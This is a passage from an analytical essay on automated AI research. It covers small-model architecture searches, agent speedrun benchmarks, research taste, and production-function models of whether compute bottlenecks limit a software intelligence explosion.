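About 70% of the designs chosen for verification held up, a much higher share than the 14% in the screening example. But DeltaNet, the older baseline, was easy to beat, and three-quarters of all the designs had beaten it in the first round. The task was therefore to choose among many designs that looked slightly better than the baseline, rather than to find rare good ideas.

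The middle stage was also a weak test of scale. It trained a model 17 times as large as the first stage's on the same amount of text. That is 3 tokens per parameter, compared with 50 in the first stage and the usual recommendation of 20. Such a short run mostly shows how fast a model learns at the start. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which also searches for data recipes and training algorithms, uses the same two model sizes and the same billion-token budget in its architecture search.

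The final test used about a thousand times as much compute per model as the first, so it is the most useful evidence. On the average of 14 tests, the best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a strong human-designed model, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. Four of the five designs beat Mamba2, and the fifth beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points.

These differences are small enough for luck to matter. Gated DeltaNet is a later, improved version of DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of each design, and they gave Gated DeltaNet twice DeltaNet's score when they set the rating scale. Yet Gated DeltaNet averaged 0.58 points less than DeltaNet in the final test. Most of that deficit, about half a point, comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which Gated DeltaNet scored 54.0 and DeltaNet scored 60.6.

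The gains were also larger on the eight tests that the search had used than on six new ones. Across the five designs, the average improvement over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the tests used in the search and 0.29 on the new ones. For the best design, the improvements were 1.52 and 0.25 points. Xu and colleagues take the improvement on new tests as evidence that the search did not overfit. It does suggest that part of the gain is real, but one would also expect this gap if the search had partly adapted to the tests it used.

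Every model in the comparison trained on the same amount of text, but not for the same amount of time. The five designs trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could process about 20% more text in the time the fastest of them takes to train. Some of their advantage might therefore disappear at equal training time, unless better code made the new designs faster.

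Xu and colleagues also found that the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and they conclude that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But a constant pass rate would produce the same pattern even if the designs never improved. Their finding would be stronger evidence if the gains at 1.3 billion parameters had also kept growing.

Screening also took far more hardware time than its operation count would require. Training 20 million parameters on a billion tokens takes about 1.2×10^17 FLOP, or two minutes on an H100 at full speed. The exploration stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours, or almost six hours per experiment. New code is often slow, tiny models leave most of a chip idle, and the system has to evaluate each model as well as train it. The real saving from testing on small models is therefore smaller than the ratio of operation counts.

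### A stricter search in 2026

Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran fewer but larger experiments in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. Their system has 16 agents, all based on GPT-6 Astra, with instructions drawn from different scientific fields. In 80 rounds, the agents proposed, coded and tested 63 architectures, each with about 150 million parameters. The baseline was GDN2, a recent descendant of Gated DeltaNet. Candidates could take at most 20% more time per training step than GDN2, and designs that needed more compute per token were trained on less text so that every model used the same total compute.

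The winning design keeps an extra summary of the text that is the same for every query. When a prediction is wrong, the design corrects this summary first and then uses its main memory to fix the remaining error. Liu and colleagues trained this design and GDN2 again with 1.3 billion parameters, using over 50 times as much compute. In the table, lower is better for perplexity and higher for the other scores. Retrieval means finding facts planted in a long text.

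| Measure | GDN2, 150 million | Winner, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | Winner, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.9 | 33.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 54.7 | 52.3 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Retrieval | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

The winner led on every measure at the larger size, which is good evidence that the search found something useful. But the small-model results poorly predicted how useful it would be. Measured in loss rather than perplexity, the gain shrank by almost 40% on Wikipedia text and by more than 60% on LAMBADA, a collection of story passages. The lead in retrieval fell from 4.0 to 0.4 points. On common-sense questions, the winner went from slightly worse than GDN2 to 1.9 points better, though GDN2 was an unusually weak baseline there. The original Gated DeltaNet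 had scored 53.7% at that size.

The search had shown a much bigger gain in retrieval, from 28.9% to 50.0%. During the search, the system checked whether models predicted the right words when given the correct beginning of an answer, which takes less time than having them write the answer themselves. The choice of questions can't explain a jump of 21 points, because there were 768 of them and the standard error was only about two points. The quicker check probably measured something different from the full test, and picking the best of 63 scores may have exaggerated the gain somewhat.

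A separate search selected only for perplexity. Its winner had a lower perplexity on LAMBADA than the main search's winner, 46.4 against 52.3, but did worse on Wikipedia text, common-sense questions and retrieval. Some of this could be chance, because there was only one search for each objective. But MiniMax gave up efficient attention because of this kind of trade-off, and a system that measures only the loss would not detect it.

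Searches for better training data have a shorter record. *AutoData* (2026) used a few hundred attempts on a small GPT-2 model to find rules for selecting text. It reports that these rules beat human-designed ones and also worked at several other model sizes. The ranking of filters can reverse once text runs short, so a further test should use models that have to repeat their data.

### Agents that speed up a small training run

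Other efforts aim to make one training run faster. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100s. By May 2025, participants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In effect, people are screening ideas on a small model, and their work produced the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot later used to train a trillion-parameter model.

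Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) turned this history into a test for AI agents in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. In each of 19 tasks, an agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the human speed-up that it recovers:

(old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20% of the speed-up on average. With pseudocode and written descriptions of the improvement, the best agent recovered 46%. When that agent had to build on its own code instead of the human record, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

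Those agents used models from early 2025 or earlier, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models are much better at this kind of work. The agents often failed to write working code for ideas already known to be good, which is a different weakness from the one in this section's arithmetic. All the benchmark's tests used the 124-million-parameter model, so the results don't show whether ideas that do well in small tests also work in larger models.

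Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, tried automated search in March 2026 with a program called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of nanochat, his small open-source language model, and keeps changes that lower the validation loss. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model in two days and kept about 20. Those 20 also worked when combined in a 24-layer model, where they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

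If the 20 changes contributed equally, each made training only about 0.6% faster. Gains this small would be very hard to confirm one at a time, so testing them as a package was sensible. The result shows that the search transferred as a whole, but some of the 20 changes could still be useless, and a few could even be harmful.

In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy said a second round had cut the time further, to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a project based on the NanoGPT speedrun. It came back with new architectural code as well as better settings, and some of the new code helped. Many of the ideas therefore came from people who had already tested them on small models, which should have raised the share of good ideas.

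One nanochat setting also didn't transfer. According to documentation on Mintlify, a batch size of half a million tokens was chosen for the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. The larger batch size was part of an update that cut training time by 5.2%. A loop that runs only on the small model can't find such an improvement, though a rule that increases batch size with model size can provide it.

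A short, fixed time limit also biases the search toward changes that help early in training and against those that need more computation per step. The New Guard, a personal website, describes one user's run of autoresearch with five-minute experiments, which kept 7 of 33 changes. Deeper models lost because they completed fewer steps in five minutes, while higher learning rates won. *Rehearse* (2026) gave each nanochat experiment 30 minutes. Its best method, which chose among several proposals and remembered past results, improved validation loss by 10.7% over 100 experiments, compared with 7.1% for a basic loop. These gains within the small loop don't measure transfer to larger models.

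### Whether staged tests are enough

The table compares the size of model each search used with the largest test of what it found.

| Search | Models used in the search | Largest language model tested | Result in the largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Trained in 20 minutes or less | 7.5 billion parameters | Same loss, slightly better task scores |
| ASI-Arch | 20 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | Four of five designs beat Mamba2, by 0.1 to 0.6 points |
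| Liu and colleagues | 150 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | Better on every measure, mostly by less |
| Autoresearch, first round | 12 layers | 24 layers | 11% less training time |

This evidence suggests that automated screening on small models has some value. Each search found something that still worked, or at least did no harm, in a model much larger than those used in the search. Researchers are more likely to publish searches that succeed, so the true record is probably worse. But a larger test can expose most of the problems these studies found, such as inflated scores, meta-overfitting and unsuitable settings.

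A larger test shows whether an idea works only up to the size of that test. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small models alone can't establish whether a result is predictable across scale, and that researchers have to check this with larger runs. By the rule of thumb, the largest Lion run used about 1.4×10^22 FLOP, and the final test by Liu and colleagues about 7×10^20. The nanochat test took 1.8 hours on eight H100s, which at full speed would perform about 5×10^19 FLOP. Even the Lion run is about 70,000 times smaller than a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP.

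Karpathy predicts that all frontier laboratories will close this gap by having agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales" (Fortune, 2026). He adds that this will be much more complex than his own experiment, which involved only 630 lines of code.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs, had sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23% and cut total training time by 1%. This is the clearest published gain from automated search in a frontier model. Engineers can measure such a speed-up directly, without extrapolating from small models, because the trained model stays essentially the same.

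Staged confirmation can't recover ideas that fail the first test, and none of these systems measured how many they lost. Because small tests take so little compute, a laboratory could let more ideas through the first stage. In the example with 1,000 ideas, suppose each small test takes a thousandth of the compute of a large confirmation. Retesting every idea with ten times the compute of the small test would add the equivalent of only 10 large tests to a program that already needs 114. The system could then promote ideas that trail in both tests but by less in the larger one.

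This would save some ideas whose gains grow steadily with compute. It would also let through more ideas that are useless, since noise in a pair of scores can look like a trend. It would not help with ideas that show no trend in small models, as can happen with reinforcement learning on hard problems.

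## Whether research taste can replace large experiments

Automated screening drops ideas that show no promise in small models. A researcher may back such an idea anyway, because it resembles something that worked before or because the mathematics suggests that it will matter more in larger models. Research taste is the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments before seeing their results. If some researchers or AI systems have enough of it, a laboratory might get by with far fewer large tests. The argument needs four premises:

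1. Small tests leave doubt about whether an idea will pay off at frontier scale.
2. Some researchers or AI systems can reduce this doubt by judgment.
3. Reducing it cuts the number of large tests a laboratory needs.
4. People or systems can acquire this judgment without running many large tests themselves.

### How much small tests leave to judgment

One objection is that small tests already settle most choices. The Transformer outperformed the LSTM at every size worth testing, and the dataset that was better for models with 150 million parameters was also better for billion-parameter models about 80% of the time. Better tuning and repeated runs would remove some of the remaining errors without requiring taste.

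But the Transformer's gain was unusually large, and the dataset comparison stopped at a billion parameters. HybridNorm passed a fairly careful test at 1.2 billion parameters and then broke down at 3 billion. Even a good small test therefore leaves some doubt, though nobody outside the frontier laboratories knows how much.

Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Google's Gemini models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is cutting them down with imperfect information. They test ideas on increasingly large models and look at the trend, but they never know whether it will hold, and some changes that help small models hurt large ones. They have to guess, partly from the trend lines and partly from intuition about what will matter.

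Douglas thought that compute and taste limited progress more than engineering did. He guessed that the Gemini program would move about five times as fast with ten times the compute. The best researchers he had seen were also very quick at trying things at small scale. His account suggests that taste helps researchers who already have a steady supply of experiments, which is a weaker claim than that taste can replace experiments. Jeff Dean's 2025 description of Google's staged tests is consistent with this.

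### Evidence that judgment can predict results

The evidence on expert judgment is mixed. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which idea had won on more benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs from written descriptions, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and that could look up related papers was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585.

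With only 45 pairs, luck can easily shift a score by seven points, so the experts may have been somewhat better than chance. They also could not run a pilot experiment or look at a loss curve, as researchers normally would. The trained model's 77% may overstate its accuracy on new ideas, because it scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished projects.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) let people and AI models use the results of each experiment to choose the next. The eight tasks included choosing training text and training language models. The participant proposed each experiment, and a separate AI model wrote the code, ran it on one H100 and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

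They measured taste by dividing the compute the human baseline needed to reach a given score by the compute the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's older o1 model averaged 0.07. Current models can therefore match or beat these experts at this kind of work, and good choices save compute.

However, they saved compute on small experiments. The final score on each task came from a model the participant had trained within the 40 hours, enough time for about 1.4×10^20 FLOP at full speed. Participants didn't have to predict whether an idea would still work in a much larger model.

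The tasks also gave quick and accurate scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Choosing ideas for a frontier run is more like the tasks with hidden scoring, because a small model's score is only a rough guide to how an idea will perform at frontier scale.

Experts were still better at judging results. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which would make it more likely to choose ideas that had won by luck, as described in the previous section.

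### What better judgment would save

In the earlier screening example, 20 of 1,000 ideas would help at frontier scale. The small test passed 80% of those and 10% of the rest, so the laboratory needed about seven large tests to find each idea that helped. If judgment raised the share of good ideas from 2% to 10% before any testing, the same small test would pass 170 of 1,000 ideas, 80 of which would help, and the laboratory would need about two large tests to find each one.

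| Good ideas before testing | Ideas passed | Real gains among them | Large tests per real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114 | 16 | 7.1 |
| 5% | 135 | 40 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 170 | 80 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 450 | 400 | 1.1 |

The laboratory would now need 200 ideas and 34 large tests to find the original 16 gains, down from 1,000 ideas and 114 large tests. If each large test takes 1% of the compute of a frontier run, the total compute for large tests falls from slightly more than a full frontier run to about a third of one.

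The laboratory would still have to confirm ideas at large scale, because more than half of the 170 ideas are useless. About 70% of the ideas tested would have to be good for 95% of those that pass the small test to be real gains. Even then, if a frontier run combined ten ideas that passed, there would be only a 60% chance that all ten helped.

Raising the share of good ideas to 10% also takes fairly accurate judgment. Suppose a judge scores every idea, the scores are normally distributed, and a good idea outscores a useless one 77% of the time, which is the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' model on its larger test set. If 2% of the ideas in a pool are good, the judge could reach 10% by keeping roughly the top 5%. This would discard almost three-quarters of the good ideas, and a shortlist of 1,000 would require a pool of about 18,000. At 64% accuracy, the judge could reach 10% only by keeping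 about one idea in 2,000.

An AI system can generate 18,000 ideas with far less compute than it takes to test them, so it may be acceptable for a filter to discard most of the good ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes using a model with 8 billion parameters as a filter. The model would compare ideas in pairs and shortlist the better ones before anyone implements them.

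These figures apply only if the judge and the small test make independent mistakes. A judge who has learned mainly from small experiments may favor ideas that help small models but help less as models grow, and those are also the ideas most likely to pass the small test wrongly. If 30% of the useless ideas on the shortlist passed instead of 10%, finding each real gain would take 4.4 large tests, and almost half of the saving would be lost.

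A better shortlist also doesn't recover good ideas that fail the small test. If 10% of ideas are good, the test rejects 830 ideas, 20 of which would have helped. Testing the rejects at random would take about 41 large tests for each real gain. A researcher would need a strong reason to distrust a particular small test to justify a large test of a rejected idea.

### What taste consists of

One such reason is an understanding of why a method should scale. Shazeer's formula for multi-query attention showed that the savings would grow with longer texts and more heads, and the mathematics of hyper-connections showed that deep networks could amplify a signal uncontrollably. Neither conclusion required a large run. But the explanation for SwiGLU's trouble with FP8 came only after a long run became unstable, so this understanding sometimes comes from large failures.

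Memory of past results can mislead a researcher who lacks this understanding. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 experiments and tested whether language models could predict their results. One experiment tried a variant of the Muon optimizer in Karpathy's nanochat model. Similar changes had mostly helped other models, so a simple method that averages the most similar past cases predicted that loss would fall by 0.018 bits per byte. It rose by 0.036. A language model with no past results to consult predicted a rise of 0.035, presumably because it took into account that nanochat already used Muon.

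*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instructs a model that predicts experimental results to make a similar distinction between direct analogy with past results and extrapolation based on how a method works.

Skill at reading training curves is another part of taste. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested language models on 682 real training runs, giving them the first 20% of each run and a description of the experiment. The best models matched the best curve-fitting method on smooth losses and beat it on the noisy rewards from reinforcement learning. Given information about what had changed between runs, the strongest models could rank some runs whose early curves did not yet differ. But nothing the researchers tried reliably identified a failing run in advance, and preventing such failures is one of the main reasons for running large tests.

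Even a researcher who is good at reading loss curves also can't extract information that the curves don't contain. When Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm with post-norm, two reasonable fits to the same small runs gave opposite rankings at large scale. A researcher could have preferred one fit for theoretical reasons, but studying the losses more closely would not have shown which ranking was right.

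The third part is memory of earlier runs, which seems to help a great deal. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, raising a model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the rank correlation between its predicted gains and the real ones from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it records of past experiments raised the correlation to 0.89, even at the lowest effort. Among the 13 language models they tried, the worst one with records ranked ideas better than the best one without. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, related runs also cut the error on loss curves by 39%.

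So taste depends partly on compute, because someone had to run the experiments it draws on. The experiments in Wang and colleagues' records took 171,862 H100-hours. At full speed that would be about 6×10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP frontier run. A large laboratory easily has enough compute to build a record of this kind.

A memory of results from large runs would take far more compute to build. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave the model 244 past results. If each had come from a near-frontier experiment that used 1% of a frontier run's compute, the full set would have taken about 2.4 times the compute of the frontier run.

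### Where taste comes from

The fourth premise therefore depends on whether small experiments can teach enough taste for large ones. Wang and colleagues found that experience does carry over between different training setups. For each of five small language models, they gave the predictor records only from the other four setups. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. When the predictor picked three ideas out of 16, the average gain lost by missing the best one fell by about half. But all five models had between 100 and 190 million parameters, so the researchers showed transfer between models of similar size and did not test transfer to much larger ones.

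In *You can't skip exploration*, Sourbut defines research taste as a learned feel for how informative an experiment will be, and argues that researchers acquire it mainly through experience in a particular field. Reasoning can improve a plan, but it has to start from some sense of what a good plan looks like. General habits such as curiosity carry over between fields, but taste mostly doesn't. *My research process* similarly compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out badly and needs plenty of varied, high-quality training data.

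On this view, taste also loses value as a field moves on. Intuitions that were good for last year's models may be wrong for this year's, and Sourbut expects this to happen quickly in AI. A laboratory that stopped running large experiments could rely on its existing taste for a while, but it would gradually know less about what happens at the frontier. Douglas gave a similar reason for continuing to train large models, which is that researchers who work only on small ones may keep finding improvements while drifting, without noticing, toward ideas that do not scale.

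One reply is that people and AI systems can learn from runs they did not carry out. Frontier laboratories already train large models to sell, and they learn about scaling from every such run without an extra experiment. A new employee can read the records. Sourbut thinks that written accounts convey much less than doing the work, but he notes that AI systems could share experience directly between copies and accumulate far more of it than any person. Learning from past runs weakens the objection for laboratories that have such records, but it does little for outsiders because the records are mostly secret.

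Daniel Kokotajlo makes the boldest case for taste in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*. He estimates that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile of their profession, despite having almost the same brains and experience. If such small differences matter so much, he argues, human researchers are probably far from the limit of taste. An AI system with enough taste could work out the next design from experiments that others have already done.

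The argument makes it plausible that AI systems could have much better taste than people, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to taste alone, because leading researchers may also have more compute, better colleagues and better luck. Even perfect inference needs evidence that distinguishes one answer from another. Past runs may provide that evidence for a new optimizer that resembles older ones, but will probably provide less for an architecture that behaves in an unfamiliar way above a certain size.

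In reply to Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt suggests the more practical route of training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, small and large. No person could practice on that many, but an AI system could, and each one would give it a clear right answer to learn from. The system could then skip experiments whose results it was sure of and use the compute on those likely to teach it the most. Wen and colleagues' results support part of this, since training on past pairs of ideas raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%. But most of the available examples would come from small runs, so the system would get the least practice at predicting the results of large ones, which matter most.

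More compute can also reduce the need for taste. Forethought points out that if an idea's gain grows with scale, larger experiments make the idea easier to recognize. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a very poor version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good version, and almost anyone would pursue it. By contrast, if poor tuning wastes half of a new method's compute, a true gain of 1.5× looks like a loss, and a researcher would need good taste to keep working on the idea.

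Forethought also expects larger budgets to open up new groups of ideas that are of little use at smaller scales. Researchers would first have to judge these ideas with intuitions formed on smaller models, and the first large tests would show how far those intuitions still applied.

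## What follows for the speed of AI-driven software progress

If AI systems took over AI research, the amount of research labor could grow enormously while the number of chips stayed about the same. Some forecasters expect this to cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them more capable or more numerous, and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. The main objection is that testing new ideas takes compute, and this objection is stronger the larger the tests have to be.

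### Labor, compute and the ceiling on speed

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a formula called a production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, applies a standard one to AI research:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is cognitive labor from people or AI systems. The weight α reflects how much compute matters, and ρ how easily one input can replace the other.

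Economists usually express ρ as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing laboratory will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Labor and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1, so enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. Below 1 they are complements, and fixed compute caps the speed of progress however much labor the laboratory adds. At σ = 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers.

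If K is fixed at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches a maximum speed of α^(1/ρ). Davidson gives the two inputs equal weight, so the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 is 2^2.5, or about 6 times the current pace. The table shows the speed-up from different amounts of labor under his formula.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
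| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | No ceiling |

Ten times the labor has a similar effect in every row, so early results from automation would not show how low the ceiling is.

The value of −0.4 comes from an estimate for US manufacturing that Epoch AI had used to argue that an explosion would soon stall. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for various industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of about 2× to 100×. He doubts that they apply to AI research. The underlying data typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods are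 closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful, which AI researchers might do in days or weeks.

Davidson also thinks a ceiling below 10× is implausible, because abundant labor could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the software. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

This range depends heavily on Davidson's intuition about the maximum speed, which also depends on α. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, α equals compute's initial share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute makes up the other two-thirds, the maximum speed falls from 32× to 7.6× at ρ = −0.2, and from 1,024× to 58× at ρ = −0.1. A value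 of ρ that Davidson accepts can therefore imply a maximum speed that he would reject.

### What laboratories' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. In their model, software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

F combines compute and labor as Davidson's formula does, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. After automation, L grows with A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

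Whether progress then explodes depends on σ. The last column applies the conditions to an example with φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and a compute share γ of two-thirds.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.5, so progress explodes |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1 | 0.83, so it fizzles out |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so it fizzles out |

Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any automation. So an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and unlikely if σ is below 1.

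One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. A regression of compute per employee on relative prices, both in logarithms, gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

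But this version assumes that a given amount of compute is as useful for research when the largest models are huge as when they are small. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research needs near-frontier experiments. The number a laboratory can run is

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

where x measures how well it can extrapolate from small runs. If a test with a thousandth of the frontier compute is good enough, x is 1,000. Because training runs grew so quickly, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages even as compute became cheaper. In this version σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

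The same data thus support opposite forecasts, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier, and they are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so once the second regression controls for training compute, it can only test whether headcount responded to prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

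The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the ratio changed over the years.

The first result is also less certain than its standard error suggests. With only data from 2020 onward, σ fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67). With a different method of calculating compute prices, it was 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the key threshold in their theory. They also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

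In their model, a fixed x doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, however large it is. If the inputs are complements, an explosion would require laboratories to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that useful tests kept shrinking relative to the frontier. But some problems appear only in deep networks or long runs, which limits how far a test can shrink. With E in place of K in Davidson's formula, a tenfold increase in x raises the ceiling tenfold, from 5.7× to 57× at ρ = −0.4. Better judgment about which ideas to test could have a similar effect, by getting more progress out of each experiment.

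### Whether scarce large experiments would have slowed progress already

Davidson argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. Software progress itself increases that number, because a laboratory whose software becomes twice as efficient can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that frontier models improve too, and that better software doesn't increase the number of experiments that use 1% of a laboratory's compute.

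In response, Davidson suggests that laboratories may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. He also notes that for ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments became scarcer. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

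Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a recent estimate that total AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's chips could support would fall by about 18 to 34% a year.

However, a world total is a poor guide to what one laboratory can do. If OpenAI really used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs in 2024, it had enough for about 900 experiments, each using 1% of the final runs' compute. Nobody outside the company knows how it divided that compute between large and small tests, but the global figures may overstate how short of large experiments the leading laboratories have ever been.

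Scale-dependent gains raise a bigger problem for Davidson's argument. Larger runs may have sustained measured progress by making existing ideas more valuable. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, a developer who invents nothing and only adds compute still improves efficiency relative to an LSTM by 63% a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is almost half of the threefold yearly improvement that many forecasters assume. The search for new ideas could therefore have slowed considerably without a visible drop in measured progress.

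Epoch AI concludes more broadly that forecasts have credited research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. If so, those forecasts overstate what automated researchers could achieve with fixed compute. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

This weakens the historical argument but doesn't show that near-frontier experiments are essential. The other half of measured progress still needs an explanation, and so do improvements in data and in later stages of training, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments left out. A laboratory might make substantial progress by building better reinforcement learning environments, for example, though those gains could also depend on scale. Davidson makes the related point that the objection fails if AI systems have even one route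 to rapid progress that avoids large experiments.

The two sides differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as software progress equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of that much software progress in a year at about 15%.

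### Why scale dependence could lower or raise forecasts

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms give reasons both to raise and to lower a forecast. The case for lowering it is that if most past gains required growing compute, progress at fixed compute must have been slower than the usual estimates imply. The notes estimate that efficiency rose 21,400× over about eight years with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155× for runs held at 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months.

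These figures come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, which extrapolated further than the current one. The current total is 3,360×, and the same fitted curves imply a gain of roughly 70–95× at 10^18 FLOP, depending on which Transformer the exponent comes from. On a logarithmic scale, the gain at 10^18 FLOP is still only a little more than half of the total, so the revision lowers both numbers without changing the argument much. Most of the gain at fixed compute also comes from one change, the switch to the Transformer. A forecaster who doesn't expect another invention of that size should assume much slower progress.

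The argument for a higher forecast is that past progress may be a poor guide to future progress. Forethought expects larger compute budgets to keep making new groups of ideas useful, and nobody knows how many ideas the next group holds. If training runs grew to 10^32 FLOP before an intelligence explosion began, AI researchers could use ideas that are useless at 10^27 FLOP. An idea can also become more valuable as training runs grow. One that would cut compute requirements by a factor of 3 today might cut them by a factor of 100 if researchers found it later.

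The second argument widens the range of possible outcomes more than it raises the most likely one, because the next group of ideas could also be small. It matters most for an explosion that begins after a long expansion of compute. For one that began with today's chips, the question would be how many ideas remain at current scale. There may be quite a few, since laboratories have had that much compute only briefly and can run few experiments close to that scale.

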